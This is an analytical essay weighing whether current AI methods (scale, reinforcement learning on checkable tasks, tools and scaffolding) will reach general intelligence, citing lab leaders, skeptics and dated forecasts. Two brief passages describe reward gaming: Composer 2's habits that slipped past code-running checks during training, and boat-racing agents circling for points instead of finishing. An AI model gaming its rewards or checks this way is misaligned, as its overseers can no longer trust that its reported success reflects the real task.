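# The AI industry's bet on scale, reinforcement learning, tools and scaffolding, and how to judge it

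## What is being bet on

Most leading AI developers expect that today's methods, with more computing power and more practice, will produce machines with the general intelligence of a person. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who doubts this, sets out the optimists' case before answering it in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). He writes that the laboratories expect to have more or less built artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they train a model on millions of tasks whose results a program can check, spread over thousands of practice settings. They expect the model to learn a broader ability from these tasks, so that it can make progress on an open-ended job for weeks despite errors and ambiguity.

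The term AGI is too loose to define the bet. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), reports that OpenAI described AGI as arrived or imminent when it released its Astra model that month. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, because they could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the word, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet. It is easier to ask which capabilities are missing, where a missing capability is an ability that people have, that general intelligence seems to need, and that current systems lack or show only weakly. The bet is that present methods (pretraining at scale, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, tools and scaffolding) will supply them.

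Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Most of that goes to AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has taken on long-term purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. The two sums partly overlap, since Amazon, Google's parent and Microsoft are among Anthropic's suppliers. Much of the hardware serves customers who pay for it today, so not all of this money is a bet on AGI.

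### Four ingredients and one repair

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tests its models on tasks from its own engineers' work. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) gives an example in which a program tries a scoring job up to three times. An engineer complains that the program ended with a message that all three attempts had failed, even though the second and third had succeeded. He points to about 35 lines of code and asks the agent (a model that acts through software with little human oversight) to read the service logs and fix the fault.

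The complaint is short, and the logs contain unrelated warnings. The cause lies outside the file, in esbuild, a build tool that translates newer code into an older form. It had mistranslated one declaration, so the program kept a record of the first failure through the later attempts and raised it again at the end.

Building an agent that could find this begins with pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. The model is a network of simple units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and after release they normally stay fixed. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an openly released model with about a trillion weights, and continued its pretraining on mostly code. Pretraining is where a model learns the background to the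 scoring fault: what a retry loop is for, how the declaration should behave, and that build tools have bugs of their own.

During the extra pretraining, Cursor's model got better at predicting the company's own code, and its error fell along a regular curve. A fitted curve that relates performance to the computing power, data or size used in training is called a scaling law. To test whether better prediction leads to better repairs, Cursor's researchers gave a smaller model three different amounts of pretraining, then trained each version with the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better earned higher rewards.

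In that second stage, a model that knows about repairs practices making them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by trial and error on tasks whose answers a program can check. Each task sits in an environment, a practice setting such as a code repository or a copy of a website, where the model makes attempts and receives scores. An environment for a fault like this one would hold a copy of the code, the engineer's complaint, and a test that passes only when a successful second attempt ends the loop cleanly. Cursor's system draws a problem, has the model attempt it several times, and adjusts the weights to make the moves in the better attempts more likely. The model should learn to explore before editing, write a test, and change no more than the task needs.

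Neither training stage could have put that day's service logs into the weights, so the agent needs tools to read them. Tools are functions outside the model that it can call. Composer 2 can read and edit files, run commands, search the code and search the web. With these tools, an agent that suspects esbuild is at fault can build the program, look at the translated code and check whether the old error is still there.

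Scaffolding, or a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, stored notes, retries and a working loop. Here it passes the complaint to the model, runs the model's command, returns the output and begins another round. Everything the model needs has to fit into its context window, the text and other input it can take into account at one time. Long logs can fill the window, so Composer 2 writes summaries of its work and continues from them. Cursor also applies the reward for the finished repair to the summaries written along the way, so summaries that lose something important become less likely. Cursor trains the model in the same harness that its customers use, which makes it hard to credit a good repair to the model or the scaffolding alone.

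Suppose the agent follows one of the misleading warnings, finds nothing, and drops it. It has improved within one session by using what is in its context window, with no change to its weights. This is in-context learning, and the bet depends heavily on it, because the hope is that a model with enough practice will learn almost any new job this way.

In 2026, "scaling" means more than making models larger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more initial training, but gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training and from extra computing power at the time of use. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026), also describes the laboratories as intent on scaling up reinforcement learning.

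### The capabilities most often called missing

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after release, without the loss of earlier skills. Suppose the agent traces the scoring fault to esbuild on Monday, and on Tuesday a colleague meets the same fault in another program and opens a new session. The agent has to start the search again unless somebody, or the scaffolding, has saved a note. People often say that a new employee needs six months to become worth the cost, and Patel thinks the lack of a similar period of learning is a large part of what keeps models from doing whole jobs. Optimists propose a context window big enough to hold six months of experience.

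Sample efficiency concerns how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Driving is the standard example. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares the 50 supervised hours that Florida requires of a learner with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving system has covered. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the ratio is above 100,000 to one. The comparison is rough because a teenager has years of practice at seeing and moving before the first lesson, Waymo's system may have needed far fewer miles to become competent, and that system is not a language model. Still, only very large corrections would close a gap of that size.

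Agents also need to be reliable over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 200 steps without an error only about 13% of the time, if errors are independent and it never repairs one. Real agents do repair some. Researchers track the combined effect of errors and repairs with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Reliability is still a problem in long software projects. In *From Memory to Guide* (2026), the coding agent Codex worked on four demanding projects in runs that averaged about eight and a half hours, and its confirmed-pass rate was 29.9%. Adding a memory layer to the scaffolding raised the rate to 37.1%.

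Skills are harder to train when no automatic check can supply the reward. Cursor met a small version of this problem while training Composer 2, which began to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments and at times used the terminal for everything. A test of whether the code runs would not catch either habit, so Cursor's staff watched for such behavior and sometimes added rewards to correct it. This is harder to do for winning lawsuits or building a business, where the outcome may not be known for months or years.

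Patel adds that a check is of limited use if the model cannot repeat the task. It is easy to verify that an online order went through, but a lab cannot send a thousand agents through the same checkout on a real shop's website, whereas it can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository. He thinks this is an underrated reason why models have been slower to learn to use ordinary computer programs than to code.

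The last item on the list is judgement in unfamiliar situations. Transformer describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to predict turn-by-turn driving directions in New York almost without error, then found that the models' internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes. Such a map may work for ordinary trips but fail when a street is closed. The models had learned one narrow task, so the result is only weak evidence about large general systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that current general systems struggle with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems, but its evidence predates December 2025 and newer models have come out since.

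### Four claims inside one bet

Someone who says that the bet will pay off may mean any of the following:

1. Sufficiency: present methods, at large enough scale, can supply the missing capabilities.
2. Timing: they will do so by a given date.
3. Payback: the spending will earn its money back even if the systems fall short of general intelligence.
4. Research: systems built with present methods will automate the research that finds whatever else is needed.

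Researchers argue most about whether these methods are enough. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, one of the companies doing the scaling, and he puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, according to Transformer.

The claim that present methods will suffice by 2030 is stricter than the claim that they can suffice at all, because they might be enough in principle and still need decades of new chips, power stations and practice environments. Even people impressed by the models put particular abilities some way off. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an essay in which Patel says the models are on track for AGI but bets on 2028 for an agent that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including tracking down missing receipts. A delay of that kind matters a good deal to Anthropic, which has to pay about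 half of its commitments by the end of 2030.

The spending could pay off even if current methods never produce general intelligence. Cursor can sell Composer 2, a specialized coding model, whether or not any model ever learns on the job. If enough such products sell, they will cover the cost of the data centers without bringing general intelligence any closer. A laboratory could also build a general system and still lose money because a rival sold a similar one for less. Anthropic, for example, is bound to its computing contracts while its customers can leave at any time, as Jeremy Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The latest company results leave both outcomes open. Morgan Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand alongside spending that has pushed Amazon's free cash flow below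 zero.

If the research claim is right, developers could reach their goal even if sufficiency fails, because models built with present methods could discover better ones. Suppose RLVR never yields a model that learns from experience after release, but the resulting models are very good at designing and running machine-learning experiments, many of which a program can score. They might then discover the missing learning method through one of those experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as making the use of AI to improve AI the core of its business plan. The research claim could also fail while payback succeeds, if models remained profitable assistants that needed people to choose the questions. The research claim is less independent of sufficiency, because a system with every human ability could also do research. But in that case scaling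 would already have supplied the missing capabilities, leaving none for automated research to find.

The same news can therefore be strong evidence about one claim and weak evidence about another. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the news is if one view is true than if its rival is. A quarter of fast growth in cloud revenue bears directly on payback. Its likelihood ratio for sufficiency is close to one, because both believers and doubters expect coding agents to sell. If an agent kept improving at an unfamiliar job for six months with its weights unchanged, that would be much stronger evidence about sufficiency, because people who trust in-context learning predict it and people who think lasting skill requires changing the weights do not.

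## The case that the present methods will suffice

The people most confident that present methods will suffice work at the companies doing the scaling, though some claim more than others. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, goes furthest. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview the journalist Alex Kantrowitz published in April 2026, he said the debate over how far text models can go was over: "it is going to go to AGI."

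Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, is more careful. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He puts the chance of such a system arriving within ten years at 90% and has a hunch, at about even odds, that it will take one to three. Those odds cover any route to it, including methods not yet invented.

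Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Patel in May 2025 that current algorithms could automate white-collar jobs, given enough of the right data, even if nobody improved the algorithms again. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that the current line of progress could yield a drop-in replacement for most remote workers, but he worries that it won't bring the change of approach that continual learning needs.

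### Where the view comes from

Amodei says he set out his version of this argument in 2017, in a document he called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It argued that clever techniques matter little compared with raw computing power, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training objective that keeps working at any scale, and a few factors related to numerical stability.

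The best-known statement of this idea is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It argued that general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat methods that build in people's understanding of a problem. In chess, one of Sutton's examples, programs that searched deeply beat programs that encoded what masters knew.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added "unhobbling" to this case in 2024. He argued that models often have abilities they cannot show because they must answer at once, without tools, notes or room to work, and that developers can release those abilities by supplying what is missing. For example, a model that makes mistakes when multiplying large numbers unaided may multiply them correctly once it can run a program. Brockman similarly says that progress now depends on the harness as well as the model.

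Together these ideas let optimists respond to almost any failure by training more or looking for the hobble. That has been a good research strategy, but it also makes their view hard to refute, because any failure could come from a hobble that nobody has removed yet.

Sutton does not think language models are enough. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* gives his estimate that they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. It is also debatable whether the laboratories are following his lesson. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who points to the billions of dollars developers pay doctors and other experts for questions and worked answers. Millidge compares this to expert systems, older programs for which people wrote out specialists' rules by hand.

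### Old problems gave way to scale

Researchers once treated translation, summarization and question answering as separate problems, each needing its own methods. Large models trained on broad text then learned to do all of them. Optimists infer that models will acquire sample efficiency, continual learning and the other missing capabilities in the same way, once training is large and broad enough.

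Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is repeating a change he saw between OpenAI's first two GPT models. GPT-1, as he recalls, trained on about a billion words of mostly literary text, and getting better at fiction did not make a model much better at anything else. GPT-2 trained on a wide range of web pages and began to generalize. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression it had not been taught. Reinforcement learning started with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks, and he says scores on a wide variety of them rise steadily with each multiplication of training time.

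Studies of what happens inside models offer some support. Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken told Patel that small models use separate units for different languages, while larger models use more of the same units across languages, so that a concept such as "hot" or "large" has one internal pattern in several languages. Bricken also thinks models may still be too small. He compared a model's 2 trillion weights with the estimated 30 to 300 trillion synapses in the human brain, though he admits he doesn't know how to convert weights into synapses.

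The inference works only if practice tasks become as broad as web text was. The web already existed and covered nearly everything people write about, whereas developers have to build the practice tasks, and for many skills they don't know how. Patel argues that if models are close to learning as people do, teaching them Excel in advance is pointless, and if they aren't, AGI is not near. Amodei, who says he can speak only for Anthropic, replies that the company isn't trying to teach every skill and wants a broad range of tasks because breadth makes models generalize. He says Anthropic already sees substantial carry-over from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gives no measurements.

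Patel sees a hint of the opposite in another remark by Amodei, that models may get worse at long contexts because they were trained on shorter ones. Patel asks why skill should carry over from office exercises to building a company if it does not carry over from short tasks to long ones. He says he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, since trouble with unusually long inputs could have a narrow technical cause.

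Robotics is a harder case for the optimists because scaling has not solved it so far. Patel argues that the hardware is good enough and the learning method must be at fault, since a person with very little training can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely. Douglas blames a lack of data, because programmers have left a vast public record of code and nobody has recorded human movement on that scale. Both agree that models need far more examples than people do, but they disagree about whether that matters.

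### Training is a one-time cost

Optimists argue on economic grounds that models' inefficient learning during training is no obstacle, provided the finished model is good. Patel, setting out their view, puts models' sample efficiency during training at a millionth of humans'. But a laboratory trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, and what matters to users is how well the finished model works and learns within a session.

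Suppose, to use invented figures, that a laboratory spends $100 million to teach a model bookkeeping, and customers use the skill in two billion sessions. The training then costs 5 cents a session. A method that needed a thousandth of the experience might cut the total to $100,000, but that would save less than 5 cents a session.

Amodei adds that a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, while a model starts from random weights. He therefore places pretraining somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime. On that view, comparing a model's training with one person's education leaves out most of what went into the person's learning. He still calls it a genuine puzzle that models need so much more data than people do, but guesses that it won't matter.

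The calculation is so favorable because two billion sessions need the same skill. In his December 2025 essay, Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work had recently involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. But each laboratory prepares slides in its own way. If collecting examples and training a model for her laboratory cost $50,000, and she had a thousand slides, the price would be $50 a slide, and she would have a different small task the following week.

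Patel thinks most jobs are full of tasks like this, which is the best objection to the economic argument. Bricken replies that people need more teaching than we remember. Somebody who opens Photoshop for the first time, for example, will probably watch a demonstration. That is true, but one demonstration is usually enough to get them started. Douglas makes a stronger argument by comparing the cost of training data with the total salaries for a common kind of work, where the data is plainly worth paying for. The comparison doesn't help with rare tasks, or with skills such as winning an election, which can't be practiced a thousand times however much money is spent.

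### Context in place of new weights

Amodei would handle the biologist's slides, and local knowledge in general, through the context window. His case needs three things to be true:

1. Most of what a worker learns on the job is information that somebody could record.
2. A model that reads the record can use it about as well as the worker does.
3. Context windows will become large enough to hold it.

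A model may be able to learn a job while its weights stay fixed. Amodei's best example is coding. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model reads the code into its context and starts work. Amodei says people seldom complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lacks a year's experience at the company.

This would take a window of roughly 20 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. A person who did nothing but read for six months of eight-hour working days, at 250 words a minute, would get through about that much, or 15 million words. Amodei talks of windows of a million tokens. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that context lengths grow by a factor of 30 a year, which would close the gap within a year. But Patel told Amodei that windows grew from 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between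 2020 and 2023 and then stayed in roughly the same range for about two years. Amodei calls extending them further an engineering problem of training on longer inputs and finding the memory to serve them.

Even with a large enough context window, a model probably cannot acquire a worker's skill by reading a written record. Patel points out that code is unusual because the codebase is a written memory of the project. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, and much of what they learn is never written down. When he asks models to pick the best clips from a transcript, he rates their work seven out of ten, and he cannot coach them toward a nine as he would an employee.

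*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that takes notes and documentation seriously as a substitute, makes a similar distinction. Good notes give a model the facts it needs for a task, but according to the essay, only the next generation of models will be better at working out what nobody told them.

One decent reply, from a reader of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, is that a model working through a long context can do much more than it can in a single step, and that reinforcement learning can make it more likely to learn along the way. Another, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, is an analogy with aircraft, which needed powerful engines and fixed wings but never had to flap. Much of the field is working on this assumption. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that researchers now largely treat continual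 learning as a problem of managing context, though this is not evidence that the approach will work.

### Many copies can pool what they learn

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, suggests in a comment on Patel's December 2025 essay that a company of AI agents could get around slow learning. Tens of thousands of copies could do jobs while others study the records, notice which skills are missing, build environments for those skills and retrain the model. The company might need a thousand times as much experience as a person to get good at something, but it would still learn faster because it would gather experience in so many places at once.

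His figures imply that the copies will learn a job sooner than a person if the number of copies is greater than the number of times more experience they need. If a person masters a job in 1,000 hours, agents that need a thousand times the experience need a million hours, which 10,000 of them can accumulate in 100 hours each. At the millionfold ratio that Patel quotes for training, they need a billion hours, or 100,000 each, which is more than eleven years without a break. The thousandfold ratio is Kokotajlo's illustration, not a measurement. A model that already knows a great deal may need much less than a million times a person's experience to learn one more job, but the argument depends on how much less.

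It also assumes that the copies learn different things. Patel expects the first thousand agents working as consultants to learn a lot and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth will see anything important that the others missed. Lambert similarly says that research agents built on similar models tend to come up with the same solutions. Copies also cannot gather some kinds of experience in parallel. Kokotajlo's own example is war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

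*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that regularly training new models on past work is not continual learning. The essay accepts that Anthropic might get very powerful coding agents if it trained a new model on successful coding sessions every month. That would be enough for many customers, but it would not help with a job that changes from week to week, or with one that only a few people in the world do.

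Each argument partly makes up for the limits of the others. Training is worthwhile for common skills, context can supply local facts, and pooling experience works where many copies do similar jobs. Together they still don't cover skills that are rare, unwritten and slow to show results, such as a good editor's feel for one particular audience. A model could lack most of these skills and still do a great deal of office work, so Douglas's claim is easier to defend than Brockman's.

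### What its holders concede

Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models. Brockman answered "absolutely, yes" and explained that a company with limited computing power has to choose. Amodei's one fundamental doubt is about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Douglas said in 2025 that there was no evidence that models learn as efficiently as people. He left open whether written notes would be enough for learning on the job or whether the model's weights would have to change.

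Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, concedes more by putting the chance that one or two big ideas are missing at roughly 50%. Even his hopeful case is that existing techniques might scale to AGI "with some innovation". Transformer also reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer to study new architectures. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The hire fits poorly with Brockman's certainty but doesn't contradict it, since a company can want a cheaper or faster design while believing that the present one would reach AGI.

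Whether a new architecture would count against the bet depends on how broadly the current paradigm is defined. In AXRP's *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025), Samuel Albanie of Google DeepMind says that further steps like the one from convolutional networks, an earlier design, to transformers would plausibly still belong to the current paradigm. His example of something outside it is brain uploading, in which learning would not play a pivotal part. By that standard, almost any success would vindicate the optimists. The narrower claim that pretraining, RLVR, tools and scaffolding will suffice could turn out false. It would fail, even though Albanie's broader claim would still hold, if models came to learn on the job only after someone invented a new way of updating their weights.

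### Forecasts that have come due

In 2025 Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel in February 2026 that this had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, and that it was a very weak test anyway. The forecast, as he recalled it, was not limited to certain places. For software in general, it seems to have missed its deadline, which was the end of 2025 at the latest.

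People who expect the present methods to suffice have been disappointed by computer use more than once. In May 2025 Douglas admitted that he had expected models to be a little better at it by then, and called the shortfall a temporary lapse. Patel then asked whether, by May 2026, he could tell a model to open Photoshop and apply three effects in sequence. "Totally," said Douglas, and he gave the same answer when Patel inferred that flight booking would be completely solved. In June 2026, a month after the deadline, Patel asked why progress on computer use had been so slow, and wrote that it might be solved soon. He wasn't testing either task, but the flight-booking forecast looks wrong, because completely solving a task is a high bar.

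Critics have more complaints, some of them less exact. R&D World quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and veteran skeptic, as saying that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted GPT-5 for three years and that the model was "just okay" when it came out. That is a fair complaint about salesmanship, but it doesn't include a dated forecast that failed.

The optimists have also been right about things that many people doubted. In 2023 Amodei predicted that within three years an hour's conversation with a model would be hard to tell from one with a well-educated person. Patel agrees that Amodei was right, but he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work, and it bothers him that it hadn't. If that case is typical, a forecaster should trust the optimists more when they predict what a model will be able to do than when they predict, or let others assume, which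 jobs it will take over.

Several larger forecasts are still open. Anthropic has predicted systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually by late 2026 or early 2027, though Amodei says he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. Brockman said in the spring of 2026 that AGI would arrive within the next couple of years. Douglas made two forecasts with a firmer deadline, the end of 2026. He said that by then models would reliably handle company expense reports and refer doubtful items to a person, and that continual learning would probably be solved.

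## The case that a way of learning is missing

Several well-known researchers expect current methods to keep producing better models but still fall short of general intelligence, because the models lack some way of learning that people have. They disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks models are learning to predict the wrong things. Rich Sutton and his former student David Silver think models should learn from their own experience instead of from human text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks models generalize far worse than people for reasons the field does not yet understand. Gary Marcus and Yuan Cao want systems that work with explicit symbols.

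These researchers have not always been allies. Marcus (2025) recalls in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that LeCun was among the people who ridiculed his article "Deep learning is hitting a wall" when it was published in March 2022. Sutton has since praised Marcus for his criticism of language models, according to R&D World. But Marcus wants to build in structure that people have worked out, which is close to what Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" warned against. The researchers' proposals differ enough that if one is right, most of the others are wrong.

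### Predicting states of the world

Predicting the next token works well for text because the possible tokens form a fixed list, and the model can give each one a probability. Video is harder because a model predicting every pixel of the next second of a street scene must guess how each leaf will move, which is nearly impossible and rarely matters.

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* dates to 2022. It predicts a summary of what comes next and leaves out the detail. Take a video of a cup sliding off a table. Training works roughly like this:

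1. The system takes two parts of the video, such as the second in which the cup slides and the second in which it falls.
2. A network known as an encoder turns each part into a list of numbers, its abstract state. A good state keeps the cup's position and speed and drops the grain of the wood.
3. Another network, the predictor, takes the state of the first part and predicts the state of the second.
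4. Training measures the distance between the predicted state and the actual one, and adjusts the weights to shrink it.
5. A safeguard rules out a useless solution. If the encoder gave every video the same numbers, every prediction would be perfect, so the designers may add a penalty for states that are too much alike.

Training reduces the distance between P(E(x)) and E(y), where E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and x and y are the two parts of the video. A model that generates video has to match y itself, including details such as leaves.

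For a system to choose actions, its predictor also needs a possible next action as input. A robot can then use the model to predict the state that each of many actions would lead to, and carry out the one whose result comes closest to its goal. LeCun hopes the same method will eventually work for abstract plans, such as when a manager who wants to enter a new market breaks that goal into steps and smaller steps. People who favor these "world models" suspect that language models do this kind of planning unreliably because they have a poor model of cause and effect.

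There is some evidence that the design works. Transformer describes a robot that used V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of the design, to move particular objects on command without having seen them before. That is real generalization, but planning with world models is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks like this one.

It is less clear that predicting text prevents a model from learning how the world works. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. By contrast, the models in the experiment with New York driving directions learned accurate directions but a nonsensical map. Both experiments used narrowly trained models, so they provide little evidence about the largest general ones.

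Even if LeCun is right about the design of world models, they may also need a great deal of scaling, including very large data centers. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose versions to GPT-2. The data they need is harder to find than text was, so startups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

Before he left Meta, LeCun said that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considered large language models a dead end in July 2026. The earlier remark is easy to defend, because the laboratories no longer rely on scaling language models alone. Calling the models a dead end is a much stronger claim, and it is hard to test without a deadline.

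### Learning from experience

Sutton objects that today's models stop learning. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, he says nobody used to need the phrase "continual learning" because all learning was continual. He thinks it has to be, because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator (the "big world hypothesis"), so whatever an agent knows is only an approximation that it must keep updating. For the same reason, he calls synthetic data, which comes from models and simulators, "a big mistake".

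The kind of learning he has in mind goes back to the 1980s, when he and Andrew Barto gave a mathematical account of temporal difference learning. An agent keeps an estimate, V, of how well things are likely to go from its present situation. After each step it compares that estimate with what it has just found out:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after the step, r is any reward the agent received, and γ is a number, at most one, that discounts later rewards. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60% and, one move later, at 30%. It has received no reward yet, so with γ at one the error is −0.3. The program lowers its estimate of the earlier position before the game ends. An agent can keep learning this way without a teacher or an answer key, as long as it has some source of reward.

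In June 2026 Sutton argued that generative AI is good at imitation but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own output, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. This is one of the few specific claims by skeptics about what present methods will not do, but it looks too strong. A model does not have to evaluate its own proof if a separate program can check it, and RLVR uses the results of such checks to change the model's weights. Brockman says one of OpenAI's models took 12 hours to solve a problem that a physicist had been working on for some time, although he is describing his own company's product. Sutton's argument applies better to work that no program can check, or to deciding which problems are worth solving.

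Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026, would leave out human data altogether. His best evidence is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without training on any human games. In 2017 it beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, and the same algorithm beat specialized programs at other games. Silver is betting that this way of learning could also work for problems like protein folding, even though AlphaZero's knowledge of chess would not transfer to them.

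Chess is well suited to learning from experience because the rules are exact, the winner is clear and each extra game takes very little computation. If Sutton is right that no simulator can match the real world, AlphaZero is a poor guide to how well Silver's approach will work outside games. Choosing the reward is also difficult. In OpenAI's early days, researchers trained agents on a boat-racing game, and the agents drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Training a model on human text first at least gives it some information about the purpose of a race.

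When Silver announced his new company, he wrote that other forms of AI, including language and code, "will succeed in my absence". He thinks his approach will achieve more, but even if he is right, present methods could still achieve a great deal.

### Generalizing worse than people

Sutskever told Patel in a November 2025 interview (*Ilya Sutskever*) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His doubts carry some weight because he helped start the era of scaling with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system.

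Sutskever asked Patel to imagine two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every known problem and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student but even more extreme, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate variations on them.

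This would help explain why the models of the time did well on hard tests but could get stuck on simple repairs, which puzzled him. A model asked to fix a bug would introduce a second one, and when told about the second, it would bring back the first. He suggested that reinforcement learning might make models too single-minded. He also suspected that researchers, without quite meaning to, choose practice tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. If so, the laboratories are partly to blame for the gap between test results and practical performance, and better practice tasks would close some of it.

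Amodei answers such comparisons by saying that evolution gives people a head start, and Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. Sutskever remembers being fascinated by cars at five, and thinks he could already recognize them well enough to drive. But our ancestors had no use for algebra or computer code, and people learn those quickly and reliably too. He concludes that people may have "better machine learning, period".

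That is a good reply to the idea that evolution built useful knowledge into our brains. But evolution could still have produced the better learning method itself, in which case an optimist can hope that enough training will produce one inside a model. In-context learning is the obvious candidate, so the disagreement is then about how good in-context learning can get.

Sutskever thinks part of the human advantage may be an internal sense of how things are going, which plays the role of V in Sutton's equation. A teenager learning to drive can tell right away that she is driving badly. In reinforcement learning as he describes it, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score and can learn anything. He also recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible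 financial decisions. Sutskever wonders whether emotions give people a robust sense of value that models lack.

A sense of value can't be the whole answer, because Sutskever says a model could learn the same things without one, only more slowly. He describes the problem clearly, and others can measure it, but he won't discuss his ideas about the deeper principle in public, so nobody outside his company can test his explanation.

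Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, or between about 2030 and 2045. He also said that current work would "go some distance and then peter out", and that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything. Three days after the interview came out, he clarified that progress would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

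He thinks companies could earn "stupendous" revenue from the approach even if it stalls, so neither higher test scores nor higher sales would prove him wrong. He would be proved wrong if a model built with current methods could learn an unfamiliar job from about as much experience as a new employee needs.

### Explicit symbols

Marcus thinks neural networks need to be combined with a system that uses symbols. A symbol can stand for anything of a given kind, so a rule written with symbols applies to new cases. The rule "double x" works for a forty-digit number as well as for the number 7. A network that has learned doubling from examples may do well on similar numbers but go wrong on much longer ones. Marcus says he wrote about this kind of failure in 1998 and has seen it repeatedly since.

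He wants hybrid systems with specialized parts, because he thinks the mind has parts that work in different ways. His favorite AI system is DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the positions of atoms in biological molecules. AlphaFold 3 shows that a narrow system can be extremely useful, but not that a general one needs symbols.

Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and weights but always has some holes. In his view, people think with a network of concepts that they keep revising, which may be how our ancestors came up with numbers or entropy. A language model's design and weights are fixed after training, so he thinks it can recombine what it has stored but cannot produce a truly new idea by itself. He would connect it to a symbolic system whose concepts can change.

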